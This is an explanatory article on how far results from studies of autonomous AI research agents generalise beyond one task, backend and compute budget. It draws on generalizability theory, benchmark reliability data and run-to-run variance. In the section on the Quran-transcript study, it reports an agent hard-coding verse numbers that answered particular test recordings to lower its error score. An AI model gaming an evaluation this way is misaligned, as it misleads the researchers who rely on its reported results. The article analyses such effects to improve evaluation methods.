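# External validity in studies of autonomous AI research agents: what one task, one agent backend and one compute budget can show

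## What a single-configuration study is and what it is asked to show

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusion holds outside the conditions in which the researchers reached it. Researchers in psychology and medicine have long worried about it, because a treatment that helps volunteers or college students may help other people less. The same concern applies to studies of research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and act on the results without a person directing each step. Many of these studies test an agent on one research problem, with one language model and its software, under one limit on time or money. They report a number, such as the lowest error the agent reached, and readers use it to draw conclusions about AI research in general.

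### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small example that many later studies build on, gives a coding agent a working program for training a small language model and leaves it to experiment overnight on a single graphics processor (GPU). The agent may not change prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and the scoring function. It may change anything in train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The human edits program.md, which holds the agent's instructions in plain English.

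The agent changes something in train.py and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The program reports the validation loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

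An edit can be very small. In one run of this loop described in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), the agent raised one of the optimizer's averaging constants from 0.95 to 0.97 at iteration 14 and replaced a normalization layer with a simpler kind at iteration 27. Small edits can add up, though. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy had an agent run 700 experiments over two days, and it found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, the model trained 11% faster.

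The loop is simple enough to fix the vocabulary on.

| Term | Meaning | In a night of autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One research problem with its data, starting code and scoring rule | Lower this small model's validation loss by editing train.py |
| Scaffold, or harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop | The Codex command-line tool, for example |
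| Agent backend | The language model together with its scaffold | GPT-5.5 in Codex, for example |
| Compute budget | The limit on a run's training time, tokens, money or hours | One GPU for one night, five minutes per experiment |
| Run | One complete attempt by an agent, or by a team of agents that share findings | The whole night, with its hundred or so experiments |
| Configuration | One combination of task, agent backend and compute budget | Everything above, taken together |

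People who train models also call each five-minute training a "run", which can make Karpathy's two-day agent run look like 700 observations. For most questions about the agent, it is one observation, because each experiment starts from the results of earlier ones, so an early lucky find affects all the later experiments.

The other is the backend. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so nobody can credit the score to the model alone. Some writers also separate "harness" from "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop of code that queries the model, carries out its tool calls and ends the session. The distinction hardly matters for validity, since both are software that could have been different.

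The file program.md fits more than one category in the table. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) treats it as the task specification, which tells the agent to minimize the loss, edit only train.py, leave the time limit and the scoring function alone, and count a crash as a failed experiment. But the same file can also hold advice on how to search, which is closer to scaffold. Two studies can therefore have nominally the same task but give their agents different help.

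A careful study records its whole configuration. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) applies Karpathy's loop to a different task, identifying which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript. It lists the version of each command-line tool, the model behind it, the reasoning setting, the permissions, the limit (30 experiments or one hour), the laptop, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data. It tests two configurations, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, with three runs of each. A single-configuration study has only one such list, however many runs it includes. It can still compare two things, such as a lone agent and a team, provided that the task, the model with its basic tool, and the budget are the same for both.

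### Internal and external validity

Internal validity concerns whether a change caused the gain seen in the study. Suppose the agent alters the learning rate and the loss falls by 0.001. The loss also varies when nothing has changed, because training starts from random weights. It varies slightly even when the random seed is the same, because GPUs are not deterministic. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an experiment on a similar training task, agents discovered this in 42 of about 100 runs. An agent that trains once per edit will therefore keep some edits that do nothing and some that do harm.

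The rule "keep it if the score improved" also inflates the recorded gains. A measured gain is the true gain plus an error, and the rule selects for edits whose error happened to be favorable. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the effect for an edit that truly makes things worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Such an edit passes the test about 16% of the time. When it passes, its error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the recorded gain averages about half a standard deviation even though the edit made things worse.

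The effect also appeared in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. When a loop reused the same 16 test questions every round, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These figures probably do not carry over to validation loss, but the same mechanism applies wherever an agent selects on a noisy score.

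A study's results can reproduce exactly and still not support its conclusion. In one of the studies that agents carried out for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran the code and got a byte-for-byte copy of the submitted paper. The agent's draft reported an improvement from adding embeddings, which are numerical representations of the data. But in the agent's own controls, shuffling the embeddings or changing the random seed produced changes just as large. The revised draft stated that the agent had not shown that the embeddings caused the improvement.

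External validity concerns whether the same change would also cause a gain with other data, another model, another backend or a longer budget. If the original gain was noise, there is no effect to carry over. A real gain carries over unless its size depends on something the study held constant, a dependence statisticians call an interaction. An artificial setting is therefore not a flaw in itself. The tiny size of Karpathy's model, for example, is a problem only if the same edits help large models less, and a serious one if they don't help large models at all.

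Autoresearch's design likely creates an interaction between the GPU and the edits being tested. Each experiment has a five-minute limit in wall-clock time, so a faster GPU gets through more training, and the edits that win there may not win on a slower one. Karpathy notes that the loop finds the best model for one's own machine in that time, but that people with different machines cannot compare results. The usual way to measure how much each condition matters in general is to divide the variation in scores into variance components, one for each condition or combination of conditions.

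The study on Quran transcripts includes a case that falls between internal and external validity. In the first round, Codex reached an average error score of 0.0071, less than a tenth of Claude Code's 0.0783. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed in by hand, many of them answers to particular test recordings. Those edits caused the lower score, so on a narrow reading the result is internally valid, but they were useless for any other recording. In a second round, Askarbekuly and colleagues added held-out recordings, hid the expected answers, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized answers and the gap both disappeared. Because four things changed together, they do not attribute this to the held-out test alone. A reader who saw only the first-round results would have concluded that Codex was far better, when the second round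 showed little or no difference.

### Three conclusions from one result

Readers take at least three different conclusions from a study like this, and studies differ in which one they are after.

Prime Intellect wanted to know how capable the agents are, so it gave 18 models, each with a scaffold, the job of training a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Across 153 runs, it found large differences between models. It also said it had no strong conviction that the methods the agents found would scale up or be useful in real training. The runs seem to support a conclusion about the agents' ability on this task, but not one about whether their methods would work elsewhere.

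In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) sought the second kind of conclusion, that one way of organizing agents beats another. Their "Advisor" agent assigns experiments to "Worker" agents, and every agent starts each job with a fresh context instead of continuing a long conversation. They tested the system on one task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, using GPT-5.5 in Codex and a billion tokens per run. All three of their runs beat all nine runs of three rival systems, which is good evidence of a real difference in that configuration. When Karpathy announced autoresearch, he suggested similar comparisons between different prompts and different agents, as quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*.

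The last conclusion is about what the agent discovered. Karpathy's 11% on a larger model is a claim of this kind. Karpathy (2025) had already set a demanding standard for such claims in *nanochat*, the training code from which autoresearch derives, by asking that any proposed change work at every depth of the model, from small to large.

A hypothetical result shows how much the three differ. A lone agent and a team of four, all running GPT-5.5 in Codex, each spend one night on the autoresearch task, with the same total number of tokens and the same number of experiments. The starting script has a loss of 1.000. The lone agent lowers it to 0.980 and the team lowers it to 0.970. Most of the team's gain comes from a new learning-rate schedule.

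One reader concludes that GPT-5.5 in Codex is a capable researcher. That claim is about an average over research tasks, but the study sampled only one task, and more nights on the same task would not enlarge that sample. The claim also needs a baseline, since 0.030 means little without the result that a person, or a plain automated search over settings, achieves with the same budget. According to Kahn, critics made roughly this complaint about autoresearch itself, saying that companies had been running automated searches for better models for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, which a comparison on equal budgets could test.

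A second reader concludes that teams beat lone agents. This conclusion depends on the difference of 0.010 between the two results, and hardly at all on how good either result is. Supporting it first requires repeated runs, because two single-night runs can easily differ by that much through luck. The comparison then has to hold on other tasks and with other backends, since a team might help only models that tend to get stuck on one idea.

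A third reader wants to adopt the learning-rate schedule. Anyone can test it without running more agents, by training models with and without it, using several random seeds, on other text, at larger sizes and for longer than five minutes. Whether the team found the schedule by insight or by accident is irrelevant to whether it works.

The follow-up studies could easily support some of these claims and undermine others. Ten more nights might put the team and the lone agent level at 0.975, which would refute the claim about teams, but the schedule would still lower the loss for everyone who used it. The schedule might fail on a model ten times the size, but that would not count against the team, whose job was to improve the small one. The team and the lone agent might both fail to make progress on a data-cleaning task, which would count against the broad claim about GPT-5.5 but not against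 the schedule.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, make a related distinction in the literature on self-improving AI systems. They separate claims about the product (the final system is better) from claims about the process (the loop produces gains again when rerun, or the procedure for finding improvements has itself improved). Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as self-improving, 60% tested the product on tasks that were not used to select it, while only 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop. Their subject is narrower than research agents in general, and a discovered training method is only roughly a "product" in their sense. Still, readers of this literature will probably recognize the tendency to check a loop's output more often than whether the loop would produce similar results again.

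### Why one configuration is so common

Cost is much of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their configurations only once because, by their estimate, a single long run costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At the GPT-5.5 prices they quote, a billion tokens in the mix their system used on the code-speeding task costs about $1,100. They made 48 runs for their main comparisons. Running every combination of their nine tasks, four systems and two backends three times would have taken 216 runs and, if the other systems and Claude cost about the same per token, something like $150,000.

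Tasks in which the agent trains models add the cost of GPUs. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours in two weeks. At $3 per GPU-hour, Karpathy's figure for a slightly older chip, that is about $42,000 for one task.

Money does not explain every single-configuration study. Eight hours of autoresearch on one GPU cost about $24 at that rate, plus the agent's tokens, so most laboratories could afford ten nights instead of one. Adding a second task is harder, because somebody has to prepare the data, write a starting program and devise a scoring rule that the agent cannot cheat. Running agents also takes staff time. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), which tried three agents on one industrial problem, retrieving telecom support tickets, found that they often needed human "babysitting". The paper says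 it is not known how far its findings extend to other problems or other agents.

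## How the variation in scores divides between tasks, backends and runs

Running the lone agent and the team on the autoresearch task for ten more nights would show how much luck affects each one's results, but not how either would perform on other tasks or with other models. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the same problem of generalizing beyond the items tested, using exam questions and word lists instead of research tasks. Their statistical methods apply to agents with little change.

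### Generalizability theory

The older theory of testing treats a person's score as a true score plus a single error term, which covers everything that could have gone differently. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, which divides the error by its source. Its aim, according to Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam's *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, is to infer a "universe" score from a set of observations. The universe score is the average a person would get over all the conditions the tester would have accepted. A facet is a condition that could have been different, such as the question or the examiner.

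*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) uses the example of students who write essays on several prompts and several raters who grade the essays. The variance of the grades has seven components. Three arise because some students write better, some prompts are harder and some raters are stricter. Three are interactions between two of these factors, as when a student knows a lot about one prompt. The seventh combines the interaction of all three with every source of error that the study did not record.

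The decision determines which components count as error. If a college wants to rank the students, a strict rater who grades all of them doesn't change the ranking, because everyone loses the same amount. If the college admits everyone above a fixed mark, the same strictness can keep some students out. Researchers who have estimated the components can also calculate how reliable the grades would be with more prompts or raters.

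For research agents, the systems under comparison correspond to the students, the tasks to the prompts, and the agent backends to the raters.

### The variance of a measured gain

Suppose that each run earns a score between 0, for the starting program, and 1, for the best solution anyone has found, so that it makes sense to average over different tasks. The gain is the team's score minus the lone agent's. A study tests both systems on the same T tasks, with the same B backends, and with R runs per system in each combination of task and backend. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The variance of the average gain, as an estimate of the gain over all the tasks and backends of interest, is

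σ²(task)/T + σ²(backend)/B + σ²(task × backend)/(T × B) + 2σ²(run)/(T × B × R)

Its square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically lands from the true average.

The task variance, σ²(task), describes how much the gain changes from task to task. For example, a team's gain might be 0.30 on one task and 0.10 on another. Task difficulty that lowers both systems' scores equally does not add to this variance, because the gain is the difference between those scores. In Brennan's example, the matching component is the interaction between student and prompt, not the prompt's difficulty.

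σ²(backend) is the same thing for backends. Teams might help a weak model a great deal and a strong one hardly at all. σ²(task × backend) covers whatever the averages for the task and the backend fail to predict, for example a team that helps one particular model on one particular task and nowhere else.

σ²(run) is the variance of one system's score when someone repeats the same configuration. It has a factor of 2 because the gain subtracts one noisy average from another, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The other terms have no such factor because they are already variances of a difference.

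The formula rests on the assumptions that the runs are independent, both systems are equally noisy, and the tasks and backends are a random sample of those that matter. The compute budget could be another facet with its own terms. Here it is fixed, so the answer holds only for that budget.

In an invented example, the gain has a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, 0.08 across backends and 0.05 for their interaction, and a system's score varies by 0.10 from run to run. In a study with one task, one backend and ten runs per system, the team scores 0.20 higher.

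The run term is 2 × 0.10² / 10 = 0.002, which alone gives a standard error of 0.045 and puts the gain at about 4.5 standard errors. With all four terms, the variance is 0.0100 + 0.0064 + 0.0025 + 0.0020 = 0.0209 and the standard error is 0.145. The gain is then 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.48. The same data can therefore be very strong evidence that the team is better in this configuration but weak evidence that teams are better in general.

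There are also two conclusions in between.

| Conclusion | What could have been different | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team is better on this task with this backend | Runs | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| The team is better on this task with other backends | Backends, runs | 0.104 | 1.9 |
| The team is better on other tasks with this backend | Tasks, runs | 0.120 | 1.7 |
| The team is better on other tasks with other backends | Tasks, backends, runs | 0.145 | 1.4 |

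The interaction term stays in both middle rows. Someone who will use only one backend can drop σ²(backend), but the gain with that backend still varies from task to task, because tasks differ both in their average gain across backends and in how far this backend departs from that average.

More runs in the same configuration would hardly strengthen the general conclusion. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error from 0.145 to 0.137, whereas spreading the same number of runs over several tasks and backends would also reduce the error due to differences between tasks and between backends.

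### What one configuration cannot estimate

The example has a standard error for the general conclusion only because it assumes values for the task, backend and interaction variances. A real study with one configuration can't estimate any of the three, because it has only one task and one backend. It can estimate how much runs vary, because it has ten of them. But an average gain of 0.20 could mean that teams are better by 0.20 everywhere, or that they are better by 0.05 on average and this task happens to suit them.

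No analysis of data from one task and one backend can estimate how much scores vary between tasks and between backends. A Bayesian analysis will return an interval for the general gain, but the interval's width will come from prior assumptions about that variation. The standard error for the general conclusion is therefore unknown, and estimating it requires variances from studies that did vary the tasks and backends.

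With a second task, a study can estimate the standard deviation of the gains across tasks, but only very poorly. If the gains are normally distributed and the study measures each one precisely, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from a little under half the estimate to about 32 times the estimate.

### When a facet may count as fixed

Leaving out the task and backend terms treats those facets as fixed, so the conclusion covers only the task and backend in the study. This is legitimate if the researchers claim nothing broader. For example, a company with one industrial problem and one approved backend only needs to know which system works better on that problem with that backend. Treating a facet as fixed is also legitimate if the study covers every case of interest, such as when a laboratory permits only two backends and the researchers test both.

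Researchers sometimes have good reason to think that a gain barely depends on a facet. The variance from that facet is then close to zero, and leaving it out does little harm. But this assumption needs evidence from outside the study. If a second task was too expensive, that may excuse testing only one, but it doesn't justify a broader conclusion.

In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named the corresponding mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An experimenter might time people as they read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, test the difference against the variation between people, and draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. That test accounts for the sampling of people but not of words, so it treats the forty words as if they were the whole language.

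Clark's remedy combines two tests. F1 compares the effect with the variation across people, and F2 compares it with the variation across words. The combined statistic, min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2), is always smaller than either. If both are 6, min F′ is 3. Combining the tests can change the conclusion. In an example presented in Schuurman (2011), an effect is significant by F1 and marginally significant by F2, but its p-value by min F′ is 0.195.

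Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often each test reports an effect that does not exist. They found that, in extreme cases, F1 and F2 did so at least ten times as often as they should, and that min F′ can miss real effects when the words vary little or when people respond similarly to the treatment.

The invented numbers for the team and the lone agent give a similar inflation. Even if teams had no advantage on average, a study that ran each system ten times in one configuration, and tested the difference against run-to-run variation alone, would report a significant difference about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. With a hundred runs per system, it would do so about 84% of the time. The difference would usually be real for that configuration, and the extra runs would make it easier to detect, but it would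 not show that teams and lone agents differ in general.

Some psychologists thought the field had taken Clark's advice too far. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) discusses common misconceptions about the fallacy. In Schuurman's summary, the paper argues that experimenters who carefully match the words in each condition, or rotate the words through the conditions, remove most of the bias from F1 and can rely on it alone.

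Agent studies usually have this matching already, since both systems work on the same task. Matching accounts for differences in difficulty, but a task can still favor one system over the other, which is the variation that σ²(task) describes. The result of a one-task study may therefore not hold on other tasks, even though the comparison is perfectly matched.

Brain imaging has had the same problem. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalyzed experiments in which people looked at pictures or other stimuli, and found that the effects were much smaller relative to the noise once the analysis allowed for variation between stimuli. They point out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the same comparison with stimuli. They recommend using more stimuli.

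Yarkoni extended the complaint to most of psychology in *The generalizability crisis*. He argues that psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks and research sites, even though they clearly mean to generalize over those too. The result is more false positives, and sweeping verbal conclusions that have little to do with the quantities in the statistical analysis.

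Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) argue in *There is no generalizability crisis* that nobody can define the universe of possible ways to study a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from it. They also argue that science already has well-established ways to judge how general a claim is, such as trying to falsify it.

Part of this objection is fairly strong for research agents. There is no list of all research tasks to sample from at random, and people choose tasks because the data is at hand and the scoring is easy. A variance "across tasks" is therefore always a variance across some particular kind of task. It is also possible to refute a general claim without a sample of tasks. If someone claims that teams always beat lone agents, one careful study in which the lone agent wins refutes it.

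People who compare agents mostly claim that one system is better on the whole, and a single task on which it does worse does not refute that. Evaluating the claim requires knowing how often such exceptions occur and how large they are, so the variance across tasks still matters. It is probably most practical to name the kind of task in advance, for example "training small models on one GPU", and to generalize only to tasks of that kind.

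### Tasks, scaffolds and models on 22 benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to existing results from 22 agent benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton, and 13 from the Harbor Index. The nine Leaderboard benchmarks supply most of the data, with 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two models.

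Their main question was how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models. For T tasks and S scaffolds, the formula is

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(task × model)/T + σ²(model × scaffold)/S + σ²(residual)/(T × S)]

The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The denominator adds the variance that could change their order, which comes from models suiting particular tasks, models suiting particular scaffolds, and a residual. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same if the tasks and scaffolds changed, and 0 means that the ranking is all noise. Because each attempt either passes or fails, Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances in log-odds rather than percentage points.

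As the number of tasks T grows, the two terms divided by T approach zero, leaving σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/S]. Adding more tasks cannot raise the ratio above this limit, because each new task uses the same few scaffolds.

A buyer may only want to know which combination of model and scaffold to use. Differences between scaffolds are then part of what the benchmark should measure, so they move from the error term to the numerator of the reliability coefficient, and the same data looks far more reliable.

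| Benchmark | Kind of task | Ranking of models | The same, with unlimited tasks | Ranking of model-scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published computations | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
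| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99 for model-scaffold pairs on every benchmark, but ranges from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would barely improve its ranking of models.

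Hardy and colleagues also introduce inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two randomly chosen scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. They estimate it at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95) and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.58). The ranking of models on Online-Mind2Web thus seems to depend heavily on the scaffold, but the interval is so wide that the true reliability could be moderate.

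Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves, even when they make no difference to the total. A pooled analysis of the nine benchmarks does not settle whether models or scaffolds differ more overall, but it gives an 84% probability that success on a particular task varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold that does well in a single-task study may therefore just happen to suit that task and do no better than other scaffolds on the next.

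In the pooled analysis, lasting differences between models account for only about 3% of the total variance, while differences in difficulty, between benchmarks and between the tasks within them, account for about 60%. Models can still be ranked, because difficulty cancels out when they all attempt the same tasks. It doesn't cancel out when a score is interpreted on its own. Hardy and colleagues found that scores interpreted this way were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. It is therefore much harder to establish that a model meets a threshold such as "solves half of research tasks" than to establish how models rank.

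Pooling different benchmarks improved reliability more than adding tasks did. For ranking models across varied agentic work, the projected reliability is about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number come from nine.

In the published estimates, the increase in reliability comes from averaging over benchmarks. In log-odds, the standard deviation is 0.78 for lasting differences between models, 0.52 for a model's particular strength on one benchmark, 0.36 for its fit with a scaffold, and 0.55 for the combination of model, benchmark and scaffold. With one scaffold and many tasks, the reliability of a single benchmark is 0.78² / (0.78² + 0.52² + 0.36² + 0.55²), or about 0.46. Averaging over nine benchmarks divides the 0.52² and 0.55² terms by nine but leaves the 0.36² term unchanged, which raises the reliability to about 0.76. By the same arithmetic, adding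 a second scaffold would raise it to about 0.85.

Running some tasks from every benchmark, rather than all of them, can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

They then checked their estimates of the models against four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores. Their estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.

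### How much of this carries over to research agents

Hardy and colleagues compare models, while many studies of research agents compare ways of organizing agents, such as a team and a single agent. The variances from Hardy and colleagues therefore can't simply replace the invented ones in the example above. But the same problem applies to both kinds of study: if a conclusion is meant to hold across several facets, more data on one of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the others.

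Most of the benchmarks are also far from open-ended research. Their tasks involve booking changes, websites, bug fixes and programming puzzles, and an attempt either passes or fails. CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench come closest, and these three have the highest reliabilities for ranking models, which is mildly encouraging. However, every model scores below 10% on SciCode, and all three benchmarks set problems with a known answer rather than having an agent work overnight, choosing which of many experiments to try next.

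The evidence on scaffolds is limited. Each benchmark has only two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark. Only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark. The scaffolds are also not a random sample, since a benchmark usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. Such a pair may well differ more than two general-purpose tools like Claude Code and Codex. Hardy and colleagues say that their results do not support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

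The estimates also depend on the statistical method, especially the estimate for the interaction between task and model. This interaction accounts for about 4% of the variance in their preferred analysis, 0.4% in a similar one without Bayesian priors, and 24% in a method that measures distances between results and makes fewer assumptions. They treat the 24% as an upper bound. The range is too wide to be much help in judging how far a one-task result extends.

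Reliability depends on the models being compared as well as on the benchmark, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the benchmark is bad. If the models are about equally good, σ²(model) is small and reliability will be low even on an excellent benchmark. The same benchmark could easily separate a strong model from a weak one. High reliability means only that the ranking is repeatable, not that the benchmark measures research ability.

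Finally, hardly anyone had run the same model in the same scaffold on the same task more than once. The residual therefore mixes random variation between runs with the three-way interaction of task, model and scaffold, as in Brennan's essay example. Researchers can separate the two only by repeating runs of the same configuration.

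## What repeated runs on the same task add

Repeated runs of the same configuration give an estimate of σ²(run), the variance between runs. This is the only term in the variance formula that a study with one task and one backend can estimate, and it is often large for research agents.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model draws each token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution, and every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a small early difference can change a whole run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents try to fix each of 500 software bugs ten times, and found that two runs on the same bug typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In one of these runs, the agent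 looked only in a file whose location it had assumed, and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, the agent searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Both runs used temperature 0, at which the model should always pick the most probable token. Rounding errors on the GPU, which depend partly on how the server groups requests, can still change which token it picks.

Training and scoring also add randomness, and the amount depends on the task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored it by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, while the standard deviation between runs of the same backend was typically 0.0107, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did. In *Accelerate Bench*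 (2026), where agents speed up software, differences between repeated timings of the same programs accounted for about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs, though that estimate is very rough because it comes from only three runs.

Tools also fail, and the outcome of a run depends heavily on how the agent reacts. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), about 15% of the main agent's tool calls ended in an error. In a variant with parallel jobs, an agent launched three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Another agent waited eight hours for a training job that had crashed, even though it had noticed that the log had stopped changing.

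Runs on the same task can differ because only some of them find the decisive idea. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six tasks. On images of Mars, Claude improved on the published model by 44% to 48% in every run, mainly by switching to a stronger standard network. On a power-grid task, the improvements were 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%, because only two runs found a non-obvious way to rewrite the training objective. The average, 48%, is far from all four results. Only one of the six tasks showed this pattern, so the evidence is weak, but the results that most resemble research may also vary most between runs.

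### One success in fifteen

ResearchGym has five tasks, each built from a 2025 conference paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues kept each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods but removed the method it proposed. An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest supplied baseline in one of the 15 runs.

That run also surpassed the withheld method, which came from a 2025 Spotlight paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The task was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. On one of the two main measures, the agent scored 0.589 and the paper's method 0.463. On the other, the agent scored 0.525, below both the paper's method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). The agent comes out ahead overall because the comparison averages the ratio of its score to the method's across the two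 measures, and its lead on the first is larger than its deficit on the second.

The agent's score depends heavily on how its runs are summarized. Its average over all 15 runs was 39% of the withheld methods' performance, but the figure rises to 76% if only the best of the three runs on each task is counted.

One success in 15 runs gives only a rough estimate of p, the probability that a run succeeds. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 32%, and even that assumes p is the same on all five tasks. For the time-series task alone, with one success in three runs, the interval is about 1% to 91%. With a single run, it is 2.5% to 100% after a success and 0% to 97.5% after a failure. A striking success proves that the agent can succeed but doesn't show whether it usually does.

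### The best of k runs

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/15, that chance is 7% for one run, 19% for three, 50% for ten and 97% for fifty. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing a success to report if it gets ten attempts, while one that succeeds 30% of the time has only a 30% chance if it gets one. A best result is therefore hard to interpret without k, which has to include runs that crashed or were abandoned. Zhong and colleagues, for example, restarted an agent whenever it left no model to score. Gemini needed more than one run on seven of 20 benchmarks, and five runs on one of them.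 They disclose this and say that it probably inflates Gemini's result.

The formula holds for one task at a time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Applied to its average success rate of 87.2%, the formula predicts that five attempts would solve practically every task, but they solved only 88%. Repetition added almost nothing because nearly all the failures were on the six tasks that the agent never solved.

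For continuous scores, taking the best of several runs rewards variability as well as quality. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested seven backends on seven model-training tasks modeled on autoresearch, with five runs per backend on each task, using one GPU and 40 to 120 minutes. The backend with the best mean also had the best single run on three tasks, but a different backend had the best single run on the other four.

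| Task | Best mean | Best single run |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling (bits per byte, lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.7, 2.086 | GPT-5.5, 1.973 |
| Image classification (accuracy) | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.690 | GPT-5.5, 0.716 |
| Predicting which molecules inhibit HIV (ranking score) | GPT-5.5, 0.778 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.803 |
| Time-series forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.376 | Kimi K2.6, 0.369 |

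In the most extreme case, forecasting, Kimi K2.6 had the best of all 35 runs, but its mean error of 0.385 ranked fifth of seven and was no better than the starting program's 0.384.

Little can be concluded from the means either. Going by the published standard deviations, the two best means differ by less than one standard error on every task in the table except forecasting, where they differ by about two. The means also exclude runs without a valid score, such as the two of five language-modeling runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved its models in a form that the scoring program could not load. Estimating what to expect from one attempt therefore also requires the failure rate.

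### Choosing a result and ranking agents

Keeping the best of several runs makes sense for someone who wants a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three scaffolds with two models, 52 times per combination. Picking the best of three runs by their scores on a separate evaluation set raised the median score on hidden data by 0.0081, about three quarters of the standard deviation between runs. But when they compared two scaffolds with the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker scaffold scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

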